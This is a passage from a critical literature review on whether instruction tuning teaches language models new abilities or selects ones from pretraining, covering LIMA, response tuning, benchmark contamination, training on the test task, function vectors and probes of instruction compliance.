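In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model gains almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, while later training only teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, later training should need only a small number of examples. The team tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 prompts with carefully chosen answers. Of these, 750 came from question-and-answer forums and similar websites, 50 came from Super-NaturalInstructions, and the team wrote the other 200.

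Crowdworkers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other models. They preferred LIMA's answer or saw no difference in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4 and 65% with an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. LIMA also did better than the same base model tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

Zhou and colleagues examined 50 of the answers by hand and found that 43 of the prompts had a training example with a related format. They added 13 more prompts with unfamiliar formats to the remaining seven. LIMA met the requirements on 16 of these 20 prompts, compared with 44 of the original 50. It therefore did almost as well on unfamiliar formats, though 20 prompts is a small sample. But these formats were unfamiliar only relative to the 1,000 tuning examples. One prompt asked for a stand-up comedy routine, for instance, and the web text used in pretraining probably included many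 of those.

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) examined how tuning changes a model's answers. The tuned model wrote each answer by choosing its most probable token at every position. The researchers then gave the untuned model the question and the answer up to each position, and recorded how highly it ranked the tuned model's next token. For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, the untuned model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. The tokens it ranked lower were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". In one answer about dogs, the two models agreed on the key word "Chihuahua".

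These percentages make the two models look more alike than they are, because the untuned model always continues an answer that the tuned model began. After "Thank you for asking! The", for example, the untuned model doesn't have to start an answer itself. Tokens also differ in importance. In a 50-token answer to an NLI question, the first token may be "yes" or "no", and the other 49 may follow from it.

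Lin and colleagues also got good answers from untuned models without this help, by putting a general instruction and the same three worked examples in every prompt. With this prompt, the untuned Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B matched or beat their tuned versions on a set of 1,000 varied requests. Three fixed examples cannot teach many new skills, so this result is better evidence than the token counts that tuning selects abilities the model already has.

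### Tuning without instructions

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, removed the instructions from LIMA's data. Ordinary instruction tuning raises log p(y | I, x), the log-probability of the answer given the instruction and input, while their version, response tuning, raises only log p(y). The model might see a recipe for tiramisu without the request for it, so it can learn what good answers look like but not which request each one answers.

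Each model was compared with the same base model tuned on both LIMA's instructions and its answers. A language model judged which answer was better, with a correction for answer length. The table gives win rates in percent, where 50 would mean equal quality.

| Further training | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| LIMA's answers without the instructions | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| Mathematical word problems | 23.7 | 30.3 |
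| Poems | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Recipes | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Short Python programs | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| Chess games | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| None, but with three hand-written rules | 24.4 | not reported |

Response tuning, which trains a model on answers without their instructions, worked almost as well as tuning with instructions. The models could not have matched a new instruction to a similar one in the tuning data, because that data contained no instructions. Some of LIMA's answers begin by restating the request, but removing most of these restatements barely changed OLMo's win rate.

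Hewitt and colleagues suggest that pretrained models already link requests to suitable answers but give all such answers a low probability. After "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", for example, an untuned model may give a higher probability to another request, such as "Give me a recipe for cake", than to any recipe. They tested this by checking whether a model, given an instruction, assigns a higher probability to the right answer than to the answer to another, randomly chosen instruction. The untuned Llama-2 did so 80.4% of the time and the tuned one 77.4%. This test is easy because a model can match the answer to the instruction by topic alone when the random answer is about, say, tax law. Comparing the tiramisu recipe with a history of tiramisu would better show whether the model distinguishes what was requested from other text on the same topic.

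The models tuned on a single task also answered other kinds of request. A model tuned only on poems could explain how US states got their names. The one tuned on word problems imitated their style closely only when a request resembled a word problem. On other requests, the main trace of its tuning was that its answers ended with four hash marks and a number. If these models had reused the nearest tuning task, they would have produced verse or arithmetic. Only the chess-tuned models reused their task in this way, answering almost everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is because nearly all chess games begin with one of a few moves.

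Their last experiment involved no training. At each step, they multiplied the untuned model's probability for every possible next token w by a second probability from three simple rules:

p(w) ∝ p_base(w) · p_rules(w).

The rules make the model more likely to stop as the answer grows, penalize tokens it has already used, and raise or lower the scores of 15 fixed tokens by constant amounts. One of these is the left angle bracket, which untuned models copy from the formatting of the prompt. Suppose the base model gives the bracket a probability of 0.6 and "Mix" 0.1, and the rules give "Mix" 100 times the weight of the bracket. "Mix" is then about 17 times as likely as the bracket, so the model begins a recipe instead of copying the formatting.

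None of the rules depends on the request, yet applying them raised Llama-2's win rate from 2.4% to 24.4%. Dropping any one of them lowered it to between 10% and 16%. The model must therefore already have had some ability to respond to requests, though only a rough one, since the adapted model still lost about three-quarters of the comparisons.

These results seem to contradict the FLAN ablation, in which training on inputs and outputs without instructions brought no average gain. This may be because many of FLAN's answers are a single label, which teaches a model little about how to answer an open request, while LIMA's are complete texts. The baselines also differ, because FLAN's untuned model received prompts written to suit it.

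Another possibility is that the models had already seen instruction data in pretraining. Hewitt and colleagues could not rule this out for Llama-2. They also tested OLMo, because its developers had not deliberately put such data into its pretraining, and found similar results.

### Style and ability

The evidence from LIMA and from Hewitt and colleagues rests on judgements of which answer is better. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, showed that such judgements can mislead. They tuned GPT-2 and versions of LLaMA with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers to a wide range of requests. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The tuned models had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organized style, but on tests of exam knowledge, factual questions and programming they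 were no more accurate than the untuned models, and sometimes less.

Training on 6,000 questions written to resemble the factual test greatly improved accuracy on that test. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that tuning helps on tasks the data covers heavily, and that a better base model matters more for everything else. This supports the view that broad tuning adds little ability, and it also means that high ratings are poor evidence that a model already had the ability.

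Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found an even larger conflict between ratings and accuracy. They tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's data and another on 1,000 math word problems from the GSM8K dataset. On new GSM8K problems, the LIMA-tuned copy got 14.7% right and the GSM8K-tuned copy got 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o judged the same answers, it preferred those from the LIMA-tuned copy 84.4% of the time.

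They also varied the number of training examples for mathematics, programming, instruction following and questions that need several steps. Accuracy P grew with the number of examples D roughly as

P ∝ D^(1/b),

where b depends on the task and model. If b were 4, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by 10^(1/4), or 1.78, taking it from 20% to 36%. In mathematics and multi-step questions, formatting errors fell quickly and levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew. Raghavendra and colleagues therefore call the superficial alignment hypothesis an oversimplification at best. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* similarly accepts that much of what tuning changes is style but doubts that this holds for reasoning, as *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) argues from its own experiments.

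Continued gains do not prove that tuning creates an ability, because a model may need many examples to reliably use one it already has. Raghavendra and colleagues also tuned Llama-3-8B on multi-step questions that contained no recent news, then asked it about events after its pretraining cutoff. Its accuracy on direct questions rose from 8% to 32%. The tuning data could not have supplied those facts, so the model must have become better at guessing or at using what it already knew. The gains with more data also come from training on the task being tested, so they are weak evidence about held-out tasks.

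### How much information tuning has to add

Part of this dispute is about what counts as "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace the word with a measurable quantity. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with parameters θ, they define

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T.

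The program can contain a prompt, compressed examples for further training or a small set of extra parameters. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program exactly, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit.

A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) was enough for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to reach 72.2% on GSM8K. Without adaptation, the three pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. Instructions for understanding English and solving arithmetic problems from scratch would hardly fit into 545 bytes, so most of what the program relied on must have come from pretraining. The pretrained 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reached 67.6%, while the same model with random parameters never got above 1.1% with any method tested.

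The best scores took far more information. The pretrained SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, kept improving on GSM8K until the program reached about 6 gigabytes. After SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 had gone through their developers' full post-training (all training after pretraining), making the program longer than about a kilobyte made little difference.

This helps reconcile the two sides. A short prompt or a few examples can get a good score from a pretrained model, as Zhou and colleagues would expect, but the last part of the improvement can take much more, as Raghavendra and colleagues found. Program length doesn't measure the effort of tuning, however, because finding a short program may take a great deal of data and computing. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also note that the post-training of both models included training data for GSM8K and for IFEval, their test of instruction following. Part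 of the drop in program length may come from training on the tested tasks.

### Unseen tasks that pretraining covered

Practice of this kind can also happen by accident in pretraining, as with the web pages of trivia questions that the T0 team, Sanh and colleagues, pointed out. To check for leaked test items, they split the items into runs of 16 tokens, searched T5's pretraining text for exact matches and inspected the hits by hand. They found matches for 337 of 1,000 ANLI premises but only 6 of 1,000 hypotheses. Memorizing the premises would not give a model the answers. HellaSwag is more of a concern, because a web page that contains the beginning of a passage also contains its correct ending. But T0 did poorly on HellaSwag with instructions, so any memorized endings did not help it much.

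A page of trivia questions or a textbook exercise that asks whether a conclusion follows can give a model practice at a task during pretraining. If these examples don't match any test item, a search for test items cannot find them. Li and Flanigan (2024) call the presence of such examples in training data "task contamination."

One study tested 12 models on 16 classification datasets and compared each dataset's release date with the date of the model's training data. The dataset was older than the training data in 136 model-dataset pairs and newer in 56. Models beat the majority baseline, the score for always giving the most common label, significantly more often on the older datasets, both with and without worked examples. The newer datasets do not seem to be harder, since small models trained directly on each dataset did about equally well on old and new ones.

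Two successive versions of GPT-3 show a similar pattern. From davinci-001 to davinci-002, scores rose on datasets from before 2021 and fell on more recent ones. A general improvement in following instructions should have raised both. Over the whole GPT-3 series, average scores on the recent datasets rose too, but many of those datasets came out before OpenAI collected the later versions' training data.

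Li and Flanigan then excluded the newer pairs in which the model could write training examples for the task when asked, which they took as a sign that it had seen some. The model beat the majority baseline by a statistically significant margin in only 1 of the remaining 51 pairs.

That figure is weaker evidence against zero-shot generalization than it seems. Judging by the reported dates, about three in five of the 51 pairs involve models without instruction tuning. A model that can write examples of a task may simply be good at the task, so excluding pairs where the model can do this could remove successes along with contaminated results. The majority baseline is also demanding. If 80% of a dataset's items have the same label, a model that gets 75% of each label right has real skill but scores lower than always answering with the most common label.

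Release dates are not a fully reliable way to tell whether a model saw a dataset in training. GPT-3 models did unusually well on one finance dataset released after their training data was collected. Its creators had tested GPT-3 on it before publishing it, and Li and Flanigan suspect that OpenAI then trained on those inputs.

They also searched the tuning data of Vicuna and Alpaca, two tuned versions of LLaMA. Vicuna's data contained 33 examples of the RTE task, and Vicuna scored 10.6 points higher than LLaMA on it. Alpaca's data contained no RTE examples, and Alpaca scored 3.1 points higher. But Alpaca also gained 24.2 points on another dataset for which they found no examples. Contamination can thus explain some gains, but searching for matching examples doesn't reliably show which ones.

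### Training on the test task

Developers may also give models practice at a benchmark's kind of task on purpose, without using its test items. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task*, estimated how much this matters for 56 pretrained models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They divided the models into those from before and after November 2023, about when developers began to report such practices. They then fitted the equation

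A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

Here A is accuracy, C is the compute used in pretraining and r is the score expected from guessing. Accuracy stays at r until log C passes the threshold c, then rises at rate α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of a newer model over an older one with the same compute. That advantage was about 7 points on MMLU's exam questions and 19 points on GSM8K.

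They adjusted the comparison by giving every model the same extra training before testing, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Afterwards, newer models had no significant advantage on either test. Older models had improved a lot, many of them from chance level, while newer ones had improved little, most likely because they had already had this kind of training.

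Two checks support this. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave the practice to only some of the older models, those models gained an advantage much like that of the newer ones, and it disappeared once all of them had practised. The researchers also changed the form of the questions. Newer models do better on MMLU, HellaSwag and the science questions of ARC when they have to pick from lettered answer options. This advantage disappears on all three when the researchers instead compare the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation.

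The older models therefore seem to have had as much of the relevant knowledge as the newer ones and to have lacked mainly familiarity with the multiple-choice format, as ability selection predicts. GSM8K is less clear, because training on 600,000 mathematics problems is enough to teach a model new methods as well as bring out those it already had.

The adjustment makes comparisons between models fairer, but it can't show how a model handles an unseen task, because every model has been trained on the task before the test. It also requires suitable training data, which may be expensive or may not exist.

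### What open training data makes possible

FLAN's and T0's tests depended on a clear separation between pretraining and tuning, which has since become less clear. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues list several models, including the first Qwen models and OLMo 1.7, whose developers included instruction data in pretraining. StableLM 2's developers rewrote some pretraining text to look more like question answering, and Gemma's and Llama 3's developers chose their mix of pretraining data partly by its effect on benchmark scores.

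If a model already learned a type of task in pretraining, leaving that type out of the tuning data does not make it unseen, and the "untuned" model is no longer a clean baseline. Tuning may also add little. When Alajrami and colleagues tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 on clean instructions, its GSM8K score rose from 79.9% to 80.6%.

A strict test would require removing a task type from both pretraining and tuning, then retraining the model. Outsiders can't do this for most leading models, or even check what the models were trained on, because the training data is secret. Fully open models such as Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 come with their training data and code as well as their parameters, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues could tell that both had been trained on GSM8K and IFEval data, and which of their own results to treat with caution.

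When developers release copies of a model from different points in its pretraining, researchers can see when an ability first appears. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) uses such copies to test when a model can recall facts in different question formats. The model could complete sentences with facts after 70,000 training steps, answer open questions after 85,000 and answer multiple-choice questions after 99,000. It needed 868,000 steps to answer multiple-choice questions with a negation, and it could not check whether a statement is true until the third stage of pretraining.

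Facts also did not carry over automatically from one format to another. When the model could recall a fact in some other format, it could also recall it in multiple-choice questions by the expected step 72% of the time, but in sentence completion only 32% of the time. A model can therefore have learned a fact in pretraining and still be unable to recall it in some formats. A copy of the model saved midway through this training might gain a lot from practice at true-or-false questions, even if the practice taught it no new facts.

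Researchers can also trace overlaps between training data and tests more thoroughly than the T0 team did. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, checking for identical passages, near-duplicates and reworded versions of the same problem. But the comparison covers only the tasks added in that project, not the underlying model's pretraining data. It is also limited to matches of the same problem, so two different word problems that need the same method could be treated as unrelated.

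## What happens inside the model when it reads an instruction

Training data can show only what a model had a chance to learn. To find out what it uses when it answers, researchers examine its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes a prompt. Some train a probe, a small classifier that predicts something from the activations, such as whether an answer obeys the prompt. A successful probe shows only that the information is present, since the model may never use it. Others intervene by changing the activations during a run to see whether the output changes. This is better evidence of a cause, although a disruptive intervention can alter the output without showing much about how the model normally works.

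### Extracting the antonym task

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for an internal representation of a task by intervening on models' activations. One of their models was GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and no instruction tuning. They gave it prompts containing example pairs of antonyms, such as "big" and "small", followed by a new word, and kept the prompts it answered correctly. They then averaged the activations at the last token in one layer over those prompts. Because the words differ from prompt to prompt, information about particular words should mostly average out, leaving what the prompts have in common. When they added this average to layer 12 while GPT-J processed a single word without examples, the model produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time.

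To get a stronger effect, they looked for the attention heads responsible. Attention heads are the components that move information between token positions. For each head, the team ran the model on a prompt with the example answers shuffled, so that it no longer showed the task, and replaced the head's output with its average from the intact prompts. The head's score is

p(y | shuffled prompt, head replaced) − p(y | shuffled prompt),

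where y is the correct answer. If replacing the output raises the probability of "small" from 0.05 to 0.15, the head scores 0.10. Todd and colleagues took the ten heads with the highest average scores across all their tasks. The sum of those heads' average outputs on antonym prompts is the function vector for antonyms.

Adding this vector made GPT-J give the right antonym for 48.2% of single words. The test included only words that the model gets right when given ten examples, so the vector recovered about half of what the examples achieve. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences, even when the wording called for a synonym. After "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", GPT-J continued with the antonym of x 2% of the time without the vector and 53% of the time with it.

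The vector had little effect in late layers, which suggests that it starts a computation that later layers finish. The vector also encodes more than a list of likely answers. When Todd and colleagues built a substitute that matched only the 100 words most strongly associated with the antonym vector, accuracy fell to 4.8%. According to *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026), later studies have generally found such vectors in the middle layers too, and the vectors still work when the prompt varies.

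A reusable vector of this kind is consistent with both template retrieval and ability selection, because it could point to a task from instruction tuning or to an ability from pretraining. In GPT-J, it must point to an ability from pretraining. Evidence that a model builds a representation of an unfamiliar task out of familiar parts would better support flexible instruction following.

### Adding vectors to make a new task

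Todd and colleagues tested whether such parts can combine. Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", one task is to copy the first item, another is to copy the last, and a third is to name the capital of the first. If the vectors represent separable steps, then

v(last item) + v(capital of first item) − v(first item)

should make the model name the capital of the last item, Paris. The table gives GPT-J's accuracy in percent on six of the eight combined tasks.

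| Operation on the last item | Ten worked examples | Vector extracted from examples of the combined task | Vector made by addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the capital | 32 | 15 | 60 |
| Name the company that makes a product | 35 | 30 | 41 |
| Capitalize | 91 | 64 | 76 |
| Put into the past tense | 89 | 18 | 29 |
| Translate into French | 45 | 16 | 6 |
| Give the antonym | 25 | 2 | 7 |

The added vectors did better than ten worked examples on three of the eight tasks, most clearly on capitals. So two operations can sometimes combine in the activations without further training, but often they don't, even when the model can do the combined task from examples, as with the past tense.

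The researchers also decided which vectors to add, much as Jang and colleagues chose which trained models to merge for translated summaries. The experiment doesn't show that GPT-J adds vectors this way when it reads a request. Choosing which parts to combine may be harder than combining them. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) found that success at composite tasks depended on recognizing the composition and matching each skill to the right step.

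### One vector or several

Most of this work used a few dozen simple tasks. *One Task Vector is not Enough* (Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina, 2026), a paper from a student workshop at the ACL conference, extended it to 3,096 tasks based on Alpaca's instructions. The researchers took the activation at the final arrow between input and output in a six-example prompt. Researchers usually call this activation a task vector. They then substituted it at the same place in a prompt without examples, and a language model scored the answers from 0 to 10.

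Even at the best layer of Llama-3-8B, the average score for correctness was below 3. The vector worked well on some single-step tasks, such as turning "It's crucial to save water" into the command "Save water", but it failed on many tasks with several steps. When asked to categorize "Banana, Pen, Shark", the model with the vector only repeated the items in different orders, while the model with examples labelled each one. Qwen-3-8B showed the same pattern.

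Tikhonov and colleagues tested whether such tasks use several vectors by having Llama turn descriptions of cars into records listing color, city and model, always in that order. They compared substituting one vector before the record began with substituting a sequence of activations taken from the matching positions in a worked example. The table gives the average probability of the correct next token over 100 descriptions.

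| Token to predict | No intervention | One vector | Matching activation at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The car's color | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| The word "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The car's city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |

The rows for "color" and "city" are not surprising, since we would expect an activation taken just before the word "color" to favor that word. In one of the other two rows, an activation taken just before "green" in the example led the model to write "gray" for a gray car, so it carried something like "give the color here" rather than the answer "green".

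This is good evidence that the model represents the current step as it writes, but it comes from a single artificial task, and nobody ran the same test on the thousands of others. The examples also showed every step in order, so the model did not have to work out a new combination of steps from an instruction.

### Whether instructions and examples produce the same representation

All these vectors came from worked examples. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extracted function vectors from instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". They used unrelated text and instructions for other tasks as the uninformative prompts. When the best models were given no instruction, adding an instruction vector raised their average accuracy on about 50 simple tasks from below 20% to above 50%.

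They then compared the 20 most important heads for instructions with the 20 most important for examples. The two sets shared seven heads in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and four in an 8-billion-parameter one. The overlap is small but well above chance, since two random sets of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would share fewer than one head on average. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone, although in some cases adding the same vector twice did about as well.

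Davidson and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of prompt use different, partly overlapping mechanisms. They acknowledge that their method may have missed a common representation. Different mechanisms may help explain why Tk-Instruct did poorly with definitions after training only on examples.

Their most relevant result for instruction tuning came from extracting instruction vectors from tuned models and adding them to the untuned versions. In three of the untuned models, this brought accuracy close to what the same vectors achieved in the tuned ones, while the Llama-3.2 models gained little or got slightly worse. A single vector can hardly contain a list of the world's capitals, so the untuned models must already have stored them and lacked an internal signal to name them. This supports ability selection more directly than test scores can, though only for simple tasks that pretraining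 covers well. In the OLMo 2 series, whose developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training, instruction vectors became more effective after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference training. The final stage, reinforcement learning, made little difference.

### A direction that predicts compliance

A model that follows instructions in general might also represent whether it is complying, whatever the instruction. Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, looked for a direction in the activations that separates compliant answers from non-compliant ones. A direction is a vector d that gives an activation h the score d · h. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen compliant case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-compliant one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

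They distinguish the task, such as writing a résumé, from the instruction attached to it, such as avoiding a certain word. The AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.88 on unseen tasks with familiar types of instruction, but only between 0.50 and 0.56 on unseen types of instruction. The direction therefore captured something specific to the types of instruction used to find it. Similarly, Tulu 3's training on IFEval's constraints did not help it with new ones. The AUROC results don't rule out a general signal, because a single direction might miss a more complicated one.

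Because prediction alone shows only a correlation, Heo and colleagues also added the direction to the model's activations. Compliance rose by 2 to 6 percentage points, so the direction has some influence on the output. They also found that the direction reflects a prompt's phrasing more than the task's difficulty, which fits the drops in accuracy that other researchers saw with unfamiliar wordings.

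Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, looked for a common signal across nine tasks, including writing a set number of words, producing a given data format and keeping to a topic. In three small models, a probe trained on all nine tasks was on average 4 to 8 points less accurate than probes trained on one task each. Probes also transferred mainly between certain tasks. Rocchetti and Ferrara conclude that models coordinate many separate skills and have no universal mechanism for compliance. But a gap of that size is also compatible with a partly shared signal.

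Two of their other findings are weaker than they sound. They removed one task's information from the activations, which they call causal ablation, and measured how much worse another task's probe performed. This tests the probes, not what the model writes. They also report that models do not plan for compliance before they start writing, because the probes were no better than guessing at that point. But the answers were collected in advance, many from other models or existing texts, and a model's activations before an answer cannot be used to predict whether text it didn't write will comply.

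*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used probes to predict whether a model would solve a problem, based on activations from before it started its own answer. For a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model reasoning at length, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.64 and a non-linear one 0.76. The probes could be detecting how hard the problem is. Still, the difference between them shows that a linear probe can miss information that a non-linear one finds, which is also a reason for caution about Heo and colleagues' negative result.

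### Experts that match task categories

Another approach is to build a model in which different tasks can use different parts, then see which parts each task uses. In *Eliciting and Understanding Cross-Task Skills with Task-Level Mixture-of-Experts*, Ye, Zha and Ren (2022) made three copies, called experts, of each of BART-base's 12 layers. They added a small network, the router, to choose among the experts for each task. They then trained the model on 120 tasks without giving the router the type of each task.

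The router soon separated classification from text generation and later made finer distinctions. Some experts correlated strongly with human categories such as classification and closed-book question answering. But classification tasks also have short answers, so Ye and colleagues could not tell whether the router was responding to the type of task or the length of the output.

They then disabled the three experts most associated with classification, and the score on an emotion-labelling task fell from 82 to 16. Disabling three random experts instead lowered it to 64, so the associated ones mattered more. On film reviews, however, disabling the classification experts lowered the score only from 92 to 89. Disabling the experts associated with closed-book questions left both scores exactly unchanged, presumably because the router was not using them for these tasks.

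The experts therefore affect performance, but this is weak evidence about new tasks. On ten unseen datasets without examples, routing raised average accuracy from 33.7% to 34.9%, and a version with simpler training did worse than the ordinary model. In this test the router used an encoding of the task's prompt template to choose experts, so the wording could affect its choice. But sending a new task to experts shared by similar tasks is still close to template retrieval, as in the experiments that retrieved a single-task adapter.

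### Features that affect unseen benchmarks

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) looked inside models for a cause of the transfer that other researchers observed after reinforcement learning. They trained two Qwen models, with 4 and 7 billion parameters, on 47,000 mathematics problems. The smaller model's score then rose from 20% to 51% on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five answer options each. Guessing would also score about 20%, so some of the gain may come from learning how to choose an option.

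The team used a network called a sparse crosscoder to describe the activations of the original and trained models using a shared set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They then looked for features that were more active in the trained model on questions that only it answered correctly. They kept the features that stood out on all five non-mathematical benchmarks, which left 50 for the smaller model and 16 for the larger.

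They then set these features to zero in the trained models and to a high value in the original ones. They also did this on two benchmarks they had not used to choose the features: LogiQA, which tests logical reasoning, and PIQA, which tests everyday physics. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Intervention | Model | LogiQA | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features set to zero after reinforcement learning | 4 billion | −24.5 | −17.6 |
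| Features set to zero after reinforcement learning | 7 billion | −24.0 | −11.8 |
| Features amplified in the original model | 4 billion | +23.3 | +28.2 |
| Features amplified in the original model | 7 billion | +24.0 | +32.9 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that the features control a general mechanism of generalization, and that the original models had the necessary knowledge but did not activate it. This would strongly support ability selection, but they measured these changes only on questions that the trained model got right and the original got wrong. The trained model's accuracy therefore started at 100% and could only fall, while the original's started at 0% and could only rise.

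LogiQA questions have four options, so an original model would gain 25 points by guessing, about as much as amplification achieved. On PIQA, which has two options, guessing would gain 50. The team reports no comparison with randomly chosen features, which would show whether any disturbance of similar size has the same effect. On the science questions of SciQ, which also have four options, amplification raised scores by 38 and 56 points. That is more than guessing can explain, but SciQ was one of the benchmarks used to choose the features.

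All seven benchmarks are also multiple-choice, so the shared features may be involved more in choosing among options than in handling new kinds of task. Repeating the intervention on tasks that require written answers, and scoring it on all the questions, would help distinguish these possibilities.
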